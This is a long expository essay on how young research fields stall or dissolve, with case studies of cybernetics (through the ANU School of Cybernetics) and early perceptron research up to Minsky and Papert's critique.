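# Young research fields that stalled or dissolved

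## What it means for a research field to stall

A research field is a group of researchers who share problems, methods and an identity, and who train successors. Some new fields grow until universities teach them and several funders pay for them. Others stall, meaning that for a long period they neither become self-supporting nor disappear. Examples range from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things that began in the 1940s, to agent foundations, a theoretical line of AI safety research that dates from the 2010s.

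Quantum computing illustrates the line, because the field crossed it within three years. Physicists had discussed quantum computers, which store and process information in quantum states, since the early 1980s. In 1993 a small number of theorists were working on them. Their money apparently came from theoretical physics institutes and other funders of basic science, according to Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied how academic fields that aim to build a technology come to sustain themselves. Nobody had yet shown that a quantum computer would be useful for anything in particular. The known speed-ups applied to contrived problems, the mathematician Peter Shor recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022). Shor writes that he sat on the committee of a leading computer science conference and argued for one of these results, by Daniel Simon, but the conference rejected it.

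Shor then adapted Simon's technique to problems that people cared about. In April 1994 Shor found a fast quantum method for computing discrete logarithms, and a few days later one for factoring large numbers. Widely used ciphers rely on both tasks being hard, so a working quantum computer could break them. Other theorists heard within a week. In August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a conference on quantum computation because of the discovery. A yearly workshop in Turin, which had started with a handful of people, outgrew its building. By 1996 experimenters had made the first quantum logic gate, and parts of the US government were running workshops and inviting research proposals.

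Snodin and Kinniment consider quantum computing to have been a self-sustaining field in 1996 but not in 1993. They define a self-sustaining field as one that can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. The definition has three core elements: researchers can expect steady funding from varied sources, many groups regularly apply for it, and the field has a clear identity, with shared goals, shared basic knowledge and agreement on the main problems. Such fields are often also respected, large and supported by several governments, but the definition does not require this. A large field that depends on one agency for its funding would not qualify.

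The exact year is a judgement. Snodin and Kinniment chose 1996 because the US government issued its first public call for proposals in the area that year, but they acknowledge that 1994 is also defensible. Publication records support the view that something changed in the mid-1990s. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) mapped who had written papers with whom in eight fields. Before 1994–95, the number of quantum computing researchers rose slightly but the network of co-authors did not become denser, which Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute to the lack of a unified conceptual framework. The network became denser after Shor's result.

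### Critical mass

Critical mass is the size and variety of people, results and funders at which a field becomes self-sustaining. In nuclear physics, the term means the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. The comparison fits because researchers in a growing field give one another work to do.

Shor's account of the years after 1994 records this well. Physicists objected that errors would ruin any long quantum calculation, because a computation of a billion steps would need each step to be accurate to about one part in a billion. Shor answered with a code that corrects errors by spreading one quantum bit over nine. He followed it with a seven-bit version and then, with Robert Calderbank, a general method for making such codes. Andrew Steane found the same method around the same time. Groups at Los Alamos and IBM found a five-bit code by computer search, and the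 effort to understand its structure led to a wider theory, which Daniel Gottesman discovered independently. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, could not get the factoring paper, so he worked out a different proof, which gave the field another basic algorithm.

Each of these people had more to build on than the person before, and more colleagues who could check and use their work. In a larger field, it is also safer for a doctoral student to take up the subject, because several laboratories might later offer a job in it, and a funder can find competent referees who are independent of the applicant.

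Below the threshold, the same dependence tends to shrink the field. In a field with three groups and one main funder, if the founder of one group leaves, the students lose their supervisor and the other two groups lose their most likely co-authors. The field then produces fewer results, the funder has less reason to renew its support, and the next promising student picks another subject. Clean meat, which laboratories grow from animal cells, came close to this in 2010. The Dutch government, a major funder for years, had recently cut its support. The field had plenty of press attention, and a plan for large-scale manufacture had been published five years earlier, but Snodin and Kinniment think the field "could still have faded into obscurity". They judge it self-sustaining from 2013, when Mark Post presented a cultured hamburger at a televised tasting. By then there were start-ups, and a 2012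 report had counted 30 laboratories.

The best measurements of how much the loss of one person matters to a field come from established science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the subfields of 452 academic life scientists who died prematurely. The number of articles by the dead scientists' collaborators fell steeply, while the number by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 per cent on average. Life science has many outsiders ready to move in. A field of twenty people may have none, and its output would then fall without the compensating rise. This is an inference, which Azoulay and colleagues did not test on young fields.

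No single number marks the threshold, but one rough indicator is the point at which separate clusters of co-authors join into a single network that includes most of the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, put that point at 61 authors for research on scrapie and prions, 171 for quantum computing and 1,460 for nanotechnology. These figures mark when a field coheres socially, which may happen before or after it can support itself financially.

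People in science policy also use "critical mass" for the size of a single research group, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) argue that a group's quality depends more on interactions among its members than on their average calibre, and they estimate thresholds for many disciplines. But *Academic research groups* (2015) notes that several analyses of citation counts found no such threshold. Neither result settles the question for whole fields, whose members mostly work in different places.

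### Five outcomes

A research field stalls when it falters before it can support itself, or when it loses that ability with its main questions still open. Decline alone does not show that a field has stalled. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, traced 175 fields through 1.5 million preprints and found that they consistently rise and then fall. It is normal for a field to shrink once it has answered its questions. What happens after a field stalls takes one of five forms.

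*Abandonment* is the simplest way for a field to stall. Its researchers stop working on it, and nobody takes up their problems or builds on their papers. Clean meat might have ended this way if no new backers had appeared after 2010.

In *fragmentation*, work continues but the groups no longer share problems or build on one another's results. Research on cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, is fragmented but was never united. Bettencourt and Kaiser found 871 publications by 1,637 authors, whose co-author network never grew denser.

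*Absorption* means that a field loses its separate identity while its ideas, people or questions continue in other fields. From outside, it can look like failure because the departments and conferences disappear in both cases. Telling the two apart requires evidence about where the people and ideas went.

In *redefinition*, a field's name and funding move to different work. Molecular nanotechnology began as a proposal to build products by placing atoms with great precision. According to *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, most of what is now called "nanotechnology" is more feasible chemistry and materials science.

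*Dormancy followed by revival* is the outcome that most tempts funders to be patient. Research on medicines made from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, started well in the early 1990s, but the medicines then had deadly side effects in animals. Funders came to see the research as a dead end. Two scientists, Karikó and Weissman, worked on the safety problem for about a decade and in 2005 published a solution, which made RNA vaccines a realistic prospect again.

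One field can show several of these outcomes, at different times or at once. Molecular nanotechnology's name came to be used for other work, while philanthropists kept the original programme going on a small scale. The classification also depends on when it is made. In 2000, an observer could reasonably have classified RNA vaccines as abandoned.

### Four explanations

The most obvious explanation for a stall is loss of funding. A single agency or donor withdraws, or grants lapse one by one, and people leave for work that pays. If loss of funding caused the stall, the field should still have been producing useful results when the funding ended, and it should recover when funding returns.

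A second explanation is the lack of a shared method, meaning a technique or tool that a field's members all use even when their goals differ. A shared method lets one group start from another's results and gives newcomers something definite to learn. Bettencourt and Kaiser hold that a distinct field emerges only once researchers share questions, concepts and methods. In DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, the method developed slowly. Ned Seeman spent about twenty years developing its experimental techniques nearly alone, and many other groups joined only in the early 2000s, when the tools had become good enough for them to do striking work. In a field without a shared method, one would expect papers to accumulate without building on each other, even when money is plentiful.

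A field also needs an institutional home, meaning the departments, degree programmes, journals and permanent posts that outlast its founders. A field without one is most vulnerable when its first generation retires or changes subject. Bioethics acquired a home quickly, as foundations funded the Hastings Center, whose report became the field's leading journal, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of its creation in 1971. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in ethics or bioethics. Open Philanthropy estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million, but it is unsure how much more slowly the field would have grown without them.

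Another possible explanation is that the field's ideas were wrong or too early. If the central claim is false, a stall is science working properly, and trying to rescue the field would waste money. If the claim is sound but depends on an instrument, material or theory that does not exist yet, the field may deserve a second attempt later.

Sociologists tend to resist explanations that rest on ideas alone. Scott Frickel, who developed a theory of intellectual movements with Neil Gross, attributes much of a movement's success to organisation, including funding, jobs, allies and places to meet recruits. In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he called new ideas "necessary but insufficient". A field may therefore fail even if its ideas are good. This does not show that organisation can sustain a field whose claims are false, and cold fusion stalled despite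 the effort behind hundreds of papers.

The four explanations are very hard to separate because each difficulty brings on the others. A lack of results and a lack of funding each lead to the other. Without either results or funding, universities don't create posts, and without posts nobody has the years it takes to develop a common method. By the time historians study the field, all four problems are usually present. The causes of success are just as hard to separate. Within about two years, Shor's algorithm brought quantum computing a common framework, government money and regular meetings, so the case cannot show which of them mattered most.

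The order of events can be misleading about why a field stalled. Funders who doubt an idea may leave before the disappointing results appear, which can make the loss of funding look like the cause. Causes are also hard to separate in molecular nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy says that doubtful feasibility may "perhaps" explain all of the field's slow growth, but it also lists other possible causes. For example, early advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged the chemists they needed as allies. Open Philanthropy is very uncertain whether these other factors made any difference. They may have harmed the field, or they may have been symptoms of an infeasible programme.

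Some evidence helps distinguish between explanations for why a field stalled. If a funding cut hits several fields and only some recover, the cut cannot fully explain why the others did not. If an old idea works when researchers return to it with better tools, the idea was premature rather than wrong. A field that never revives is harder to judge, because researchers may not have retried its ideas under better conditions.

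## Cybernetics, 1943 to the 1970s

Historians and former members have explained the decline of cybernetics in all four of these ways. The field began with famous scientists and the bold claim that feedback and information explain control in animals, machines and societies. Forty years later, its main American society had about a hundred members. Engineers and computer scientists still use many of its ideas, mostly under other names.

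### Feedback and requisite variety

Feedback means using the result of one action to choose the next. Suppose a room is at 14 degrees and its heater is set to 20. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller subtracts it from the target to get a gap of 6. The heater then closes half the gap, which brings the room to 17. The sensor measures again, the gap is now 3, and the next two steps bring the room to 18.5 and then 19.25. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops to 15, the controller can apply the same rule to the new gap.

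If the correction is too large, the temperature swings more and more widely. A unit that changed the temperature by two and a half times the gap would push the room from 14 degrees to 29 and then down to 6.5. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow suggested that the same kind of fault explains a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. Some patients with this damage swing their hand more and more widely as they lift a glass to their mouth.

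The loop depends on information, here a temperature reading that travels from the room to the controller. The arithmetic is the same whether a wire, a nerve or a written report carries the reading, so cyberneticians thought one theory could also cover a factory whose manager adjusts output to last month's sales. The loop also let them explain purpose through ordinary causes, since every step in the room's apparent progress toward a future state results from past events.

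The field's best-known theorem came from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game. A disturbance makes the first move, a regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome. Here is a small game of this kind:

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
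| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator can always get outcome *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without response γ, it cannot get *a* against disturbance 3, and no strategy will give the same outcome for every disturbance.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If each response leads to different outcomes against different disturbances, as in each column of the table, the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With eight disturbances and four responses, even the best regulator must use some response against at least two disturbances, which leaves at least two outcomes.

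The division becomes a subtraction if we measure variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Eight disturbances are three bits and four responses are two, which leaves one bit of variety in the outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety removed by passive buffering, such as a house's insulation.

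The law is a sound theorem and gave cyberneticians a common principle, but it only sets a limit and did not give them a technique. A designer can learn from it that a regulator has too few responses, but not which ones to add.

### From the Macy conferences to a shrinking society

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to these questions through work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height, by which time the aircraft might be two miles further on, as Malapi-Nelson recounts in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Wiener proposed a machine that would use an aircraft's past positions to estimate statistically where it was going. Bigelow worked on the problem too, and their paper with Rosenblueth appeared in 1943. That year the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts also published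 a mathematical description of networks of nerve cells, which they hoped would explain how a brain comes to have an idea.

From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored a series of conferences in New York on feedback in biological and social systems. McCulloch chaired them, and the participants included Wiener, Ashby, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. After Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who edited the proceedings, proposed adding the word to the conferences' title.

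*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) is the main source for what came next. Stuart Umpleby was an insider who graduated from von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. He dates the break with artificial intelligence to the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. After that meeting, people who wanted to understand the brain had little contact with people who wanted to write useful programs. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that he did so partly to escape association with cybernetics.

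Cyberneticians had no American society until 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and its founding owed more to the Cold War than to the conferences. Some people in the Soviet Union hoped that cybernetics would provide a theory for running a planned economy, and the Soviet government funded it generously. Officials in Washington began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". A luncheon club whose members worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and other employers then founded the American Society for Cybernetics, and the US National Science Foundation helped it start a journal.

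Soviet support lasted longer. In the 1980s the Soviet Academy of Sciences was still helping to pay for meetings with American cyberneticians. But generous funding did not produce the theory the planners had hoped for. A separate effort to find theories that could guide the reform of socialist societies began in 1990 with symposia in Washington and Vienna.

In the early 1970s the American Society for Cybernetics lost control of its journal after a dispute with the publisher. The journal mostly printed engineering papers, while the society's members were turning to biology and social science. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and a conflict among its officers led to a rival association in Philadelphia that lasted a few years. After the two reunited, membership usually stayed below 400.

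In 1987 the members decided to focus almost entirely on *second-order cybernetics*, which treats the observer as part of the system. A family therapist who works this way traces both how family members influence one another and how the therapist's own questions change the family. Membership fell to about 100, though interest in the approach was strong in Europe. The society has survived since then but has not grown. It planned a conference in Ouro Preto, Brazil, for August 2026, according to *conference in person*, a page run by the IFSR, an international federation of systems researchers.

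Umpleby identifies four research traditions that came out of the original group:

| Founding figures | What their work became | Professional societies |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Norbert Wiener | Control and systems engineering | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
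| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Research on social systems, including family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; a group in the International Sociological Association |

Wiener's successors could work in electrical engineering departments, which already had students, posts and employers for their graduates. Computer science soon had departments too. People who wanted to study cybernetics itself needed separate programmes. A few universities set these up, but they usually closed when their founders retired or died. The leading one, von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory, lost its government funding and closed in the 1970s.

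Umpleby argues that later researchers reinvented the older work because no programmes taught it. Umpleby's example is the study of complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, where writers rarely refer to cybernetics. *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary by Crutchfield from the institute's own press, does acknowledge the link, calling today's complex-systems research a revival and extension of Wiener's field. But according to the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, it was nearly impossible in the 1990s to find anything substantial about Ashby. Whitaker (2003), in *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, a history for the American society, asks whether cybernetics was "cursed by success", since its better-known descendants obscured their origins.

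### What held symbolic AI together

Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules, is a useful comparison because it started at about the same time and involved some of the same people. Claude Shannon, for example, spoke at the Macy conferences and helped to organise the Dartmouth meeting. Cyberneticians took much of their vocabulary from his mathematical theory of communication.

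AI researchers also disagreed about their aims. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems the way people do, while others cared only whether a program worked. In *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), the sociologist James Fleck explained that the field still held together because its members shared tools and skills, and because a few laboratories controlled access to them.

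The central tools were list-processing languages. Most early programming languages were for calculating with numbers in tables of fixed size. Such tables don't suit a program that proves theorems or plans a series of moves, because nobody can know beforehand how many steps it will have to consider. In a list-processing language, each item in memory contains a pointer to the next, so a program can lengthen, cut or rearrange a chain of symbols as it runs. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw developed such a language in the 1950s, and McCarthy followed with LISP, which became the standard in American AI. A student who learned LISP to model human memory could read and reuse code written by someone building a robot.

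Researchers had to know how to break a vague problem into searchable steps, which shortcuts tended to work, and why a program of several thousand lines was failing. Much of this knowledge was never published. Students learned it by working beside experienced programmers, so the few laboratories that taught it also trained most of the people who later started new groups.

Computers were scarce, too. List processing used a lot of memory, and programmers worked much faster when they could try out changes at a terminal instead of handing in a stack of cards and waiting. Few places in the 1960s could offer both the memory and the terminals. A researcher who wanted to do AI more or less had to join one of them, and their leaders could decide which projects got machine time. This control gave AI a recognisable centre, though such control can also keep good ideas out.

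The cybernetician Ashby built the homeostat, a device that restored its own balance after a disturbance, and the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small robots that steered towards light. People admired these machines, but the next group of students did not train on them. Participants in the Macy conferences returned to their separate disciplines and kept using those disciplines' methods.

The comparison does not separate the effect of shared methods from the effect of funding. The US Department of Defense paid for many of the large, expensive computers used in AI, and its generous funding made it possible for the field to develop shared methods.

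### Rival explanations for the decline

In 1968, Mead told the American society's members that the founders had hoped for a common language for work across disciplines, but that "the whole thing fragmented" instead. Umpleby suggests that the field may never have come together, because its members did not agree on fundamentals. They did not even agree on a definition of the field, and those Umpleby lists range from a general theory of regulation to "the art of constructing defensible metaphors".

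Umpleby explains this using Eric Dent's doctoral thesis, which argued that cybernetics and its neighbouring fields broke with classical science along eight dimensions, including circular causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each group chose its own combination of these dimensions. Researchers who saw the observer as the central problem had little to discuss with engineers whose work did not raise it, and over time the groups developed different terms, theories and methods.

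Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers disagreed about their goals and still formed a field. They seem to have managed this because they could use one another's programs whatever they thought about the human mind. Dent's account is strongest on methods. Cyberneticians who asked different questions also developed different methods for answering them, so they had less and less use for one another's results.

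Cybernetics fragmented while it still had funding, which counts against another common explanation, that the field first broke up because funders chose AI instead. When Mead described the field as already fragmented, the American society was only four years old and had received government help, and the laboratory in Illinois was in one of its most productive periods. Support for AI laboratories did grow quickly in the 1960s and probably attracted students who might otherwise have gone into cybernetics. The later funding cuts do more to explain why the field's strongest remaining centre closed.

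Malapi-Nelson argues that external causes such as funding are not enough to explain the decline of cybernetics, and that the theory failed from within. On this account, cybernetics was essentially a theory of what a machine is, and two of its most capable contributors undermined it. Ashby defined machines by their behaviour and extended the idea of the mechanical to learning and adaptation. But if anything that behaves regularly can count as a machine, calling a brain a machine explains less about it, and Ashby later returned from behaviour to internal structure. Von Neumann studied McCulloch and Pitts's networks as a model of the brain and found severe limitations. He turned to an abstract theory of automata, which led away from the physical machines cyberneticians had used to test their ideas.

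These difficulties are serious, but Malapi-Nelson describes their effect with varying confidence, writing in one place that the two men's contributions "led to cybernetics' own demise" and in another that inquiries into the nature of a machine "might have proved fatal". The difficulties could have caused the decline only if researchers noticed them and left. Von Neumann did change direction, but Ashby stayed in the field. He published his textbook in 1956 and, after a 1961 conference, moved from England to Illinois to work in von Foerster's laboratory. Control engineers could build good autopilots without a philosophy of machines.

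Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) follows cybernetics and information theory together. Americans enthusiastically took up both around 1950. By the 1970s they were starting to speak of an information age, but cybernetics had lost much of its scientific standing. Kline points out that scientists in various disciplines, and popular writers, used the word "cybernetics" differently. This inconsistency supports Umpleby's view more than a purely financial explanation, because funders and deans could not easily tell what a grant or a post in cybernetics would be for.

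The evidence suggests that cybernetics declined mainly because it lacked a shared method and lasting university posts, and that a later loss of funding weakened it further. This evidence is somewhat weak because so much of it comes from Umpleby, who cared most about the traditions that failed to become established.

### A new school in Canberra

At least one university has since spent heavily to try to re-establish cybernetics as an academic field. In 2017 the Australian National University (ANU) recruited the anthropologist Genevieve Bell from the chipmaker Intel to create a new branch of engineering. A master's course started in 2019, and the School of Cybernetics opened in January 2021. It was the university's first new school in nearly half a century, according to the school's *Master of Applied Cybernetics*.

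The school's staff study "cyber-physical systems", such as drones and autonomous vehicles, together with the people and environments around them. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The new cybernetics* cites Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of Mead and Bateson, who regretted that people had pursued the computing side of cybernetics and neglected systems theory. The journalist Julie Hare observes in The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* that the teaching draws heavily on art, literature and Indigenous knowledge, and that few of the academic staff have qualifications in engineering, computing or mathematics. The school has revived the name "cybernetics" and the breadth of the Macy conferences more than the mathematics of Wiener and Ashby.

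Demand for the school's courses has been small, and the university has subsidised the school heavily. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, in the student newspaper Woroni, reports that all 16 students in the first cohort had tax-free scholarships of A$50,000. Hare, who obtained confidential university documents, counts 89 graduates out of 121 people who had enrolled by mid-2026. In 2023 the school spent A$7 million and earned A$258,000 from fees, donations and research, less than 4 per cent of its costs. Hare's sources acknowledge discrepancies in the calculations, but only enormous ones would change the conclusion that the school relied heavily on subsidy. A former senior academic told Hare that a financial loss should not by itself decide whether a course is worth keeping.

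Bell became the university's vice-chancellor in 2024, began a large programme of cuts and resigned in September 2025. The university suspended Bell in January 2026 over allegations of serious misconduct, Hare reports. The school's non-academic staff fell from the equivalent of 20 full-time posts in 2023 to 8 in September 2025, although academic posts rose from 18 to 22. The name of the school's college also no longer includes "Cybernetics".

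The ANU School of Cybernetics has continued. In 2025 its master's degree passed a review and was accredited for another five years, and its first doctoral students submitted their theses, according to the school's *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025). In October 2026 another class of master's students presented its projects, and by then the school had taken applications for at most 20 places in 2027. It also has a new director, Katherine Daniell, whereas few of the earlier American programmes managed to replace their founders. It still depends on one university's willingness to cover its losses.

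## Perceptron research and its revival, 1957 to 1988

Research on artificial neural networks has the same roots as cybernetics, in particular McCulloch and Pitts's mathematical description of nerve cells. Around 1960, three sizeable American groups worked on it. By 1970 it had almost disappeared from AI, and in the late 1980s it returned as a much larger field. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three groups had left the field several years before 1969. That year, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for the field's near disappearance.

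### How a perceptron learns

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt started the perceptron project at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, in about 1957, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. A perceptron sorts pictures into classes. Rosenblatt's first full machine, the Mark 1, filled a room and had a grid of 400 light sensors wired mostly at random to 512 "association units". An association unit that received enough signal switched on and sent a signal to the response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections to the response units had adjustable strengths, or weights. An electric motor changed each weight by turning a dial.

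A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5. A picture of a triangle turns on the first and third inputs. The total is 0.3, so the unit stays off. If the trainer wants it to switch on for triangles, the learning rule adds a fixed amount, say 0.2, to the weight of every active input. The first and third weights become 0.4 and 0.3, the total rises to 0.7, and the unit switches on for that picture. If the unit had switched on when it should have stayed off, the rule would have subtracted 0.2 from those weights instead.

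The rule changes each weight by η(t − o)v, where η is the step size, t the desired output, o the actual output and v the input. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem stating that if any set of weights sorts all the training pictures correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The theorem does not establish whether such a set exists. Minsky did not believe the theorem at first, but later expressed great admiration for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

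In 1960, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University independently found a similar rule, in which the correction grows with the size of the error. Rosenblatt visited the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, to look for engineers who could design a replacement for his bulky motors. Charles Rosen's group there took on the work with money from the Navy and then the Army. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights, more than any other early neural network.

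The Navy announced Rosenblatt's project at a press conference in July 1958. In a simulation on an IBM computer, a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. The task was easy for a perceptron, which groups pictures by how many sensors they have in common. Squares on the left light up the sensors on the left. But a square on the left shares no sensors with one on the right, so training on the first does not help the machine recognise the second. Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in print in 1958. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, and thought two of the hardest were separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as "inside".

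### What one layer cannot do

The simplest task that defeats a single unit is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. Each of the four cases then sets a condition:

| Inputs | Desired output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

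Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than zero, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition. No set of weights meets all the conditions, so training cannot find one.

Adding one unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it switches on. When both are on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off, as it does when neither is on.

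Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer perceptrons long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example and pointed out that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layer. Training that layer is hard because knowing the correct output doesn't tell a trainer what each hidden unit should have done.

The exclusive-or argument alone does not show that a whole perceptron will fail, because some of Rosenblatt's randomly wired association units might happen to do the hidden unit's job. Minsky and Papert proved more general limits using the *order* of a perceptron, which they defined as the largest number of grid points that feed any one association unit. They showed that to compute parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one association unit must receive signals from every point on the grid. To tell whether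 a figure is connected, or all in one piece, the required order grows without limit as the grid gets larger, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some units need signals from many hundreds of points. Perceptrons were attractive because they combined many simple, local observations, but these tasks require some observations that are not local.

Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons in which each association unit covers only a small circle of the grid. Their proof that these perceptrons cannot tell whether a figure is connected has the same form as the one for exclusive-or. It uses a long figure in two pieces, whose ends are too far apart for any unit to cover both. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. For the perceptron to classify these figures correctly, each change alone must raise the output unit's total from below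 the threshold to at least the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, so making both raises the total further and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

An ordinary computer program can solve this task easily. It starts at any dark point, marks all the dark points that touch it, spreads outward until it finds no more, and then checks whether any dark points remain unmarked. Minsky and Papert emphasized this contrast. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Since Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, Block thought it was not a serious fault for the machine to share human limits. He also objected that perceptron researchers had always treated the single-layer machine as only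 a first step.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called testing it an important research problem.

### Why the groups left

Widrow's group had tried to train two layers at once in the early 1960s. It found a procedure that worked in small experiments, such as a network with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but none that worked in general. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and said this was the main reason he gave up neural networks. By about 1965 he was applying the same learning rule to antennas that suppress jamming signals. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used related methods to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to speed up modems.

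In one early test at SRI, Minos was trained to classify 75 slides of military map symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke. Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson both recalled that the group never found an automatic way to train more than one layer. The Army contract ended in January 1966. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, and won money for a mobile robot called Shakey from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The group became a leading centre of symbolic AI.

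Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. His last large one, Tobermory, was named after a talking cat in a story by Saki, and he wanted it to see, hear and speak. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, the machine still filled a room at Cornell University.

Minsky's arguments did have an effect well before the book came out, as Olazaran's interviewees confirmed. He had criticised perceptrons since the late 1950s, in a widely read 1961 paper and in heated conference debates with Rosenblatt, his former schoolmate, and he had also advised the SRI group. But Widrow and the SRI researchers described an obstacle they had run into themselves, and publications from the early 1960s support their account.

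### The money

The Navy's research office was Rosenblatt's main supporter and perhaps his only one. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s, recalled that it could offer $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's early support for Rosenblatt, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

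Most of the large grants went to research other than perceptrons. ARPA began building up a few symbolic AI laboratories in the early 1960s, and for ten years from 1964 it provided about 75 per cent of American funding for AI. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, the agency funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review. Researchers outside those groups therefore had no open competition to enter.

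Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, recalled that Rosenblatt received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until he lost most of it because of the Mansfield Amendment, which tied military research money to military needs. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's lower figures, and Olazaran found little information about Rosenblatt's later grants. Some of the money may have been for other work, since Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats and a method for detecting planets around other stars. In both accounts, funders lost interest in large perceptrons during the 1960s, after the technical problems had become clear.

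### What the book did

Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". He added that he and Papert had been too greedy, settling all the easy questions and leaving nothing for students to do.

Seven years later, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert gave a different account in *One AI or Many?* (1988). He wrote that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about surprising things that perceptrons can do, and that AI researchers had wrongly taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. He blamed a research culture in which people looked for one universal mechanism for intelligence and so judged whole classes of machine at once. He and Minsky had wanted to know which tasks suit which machine.

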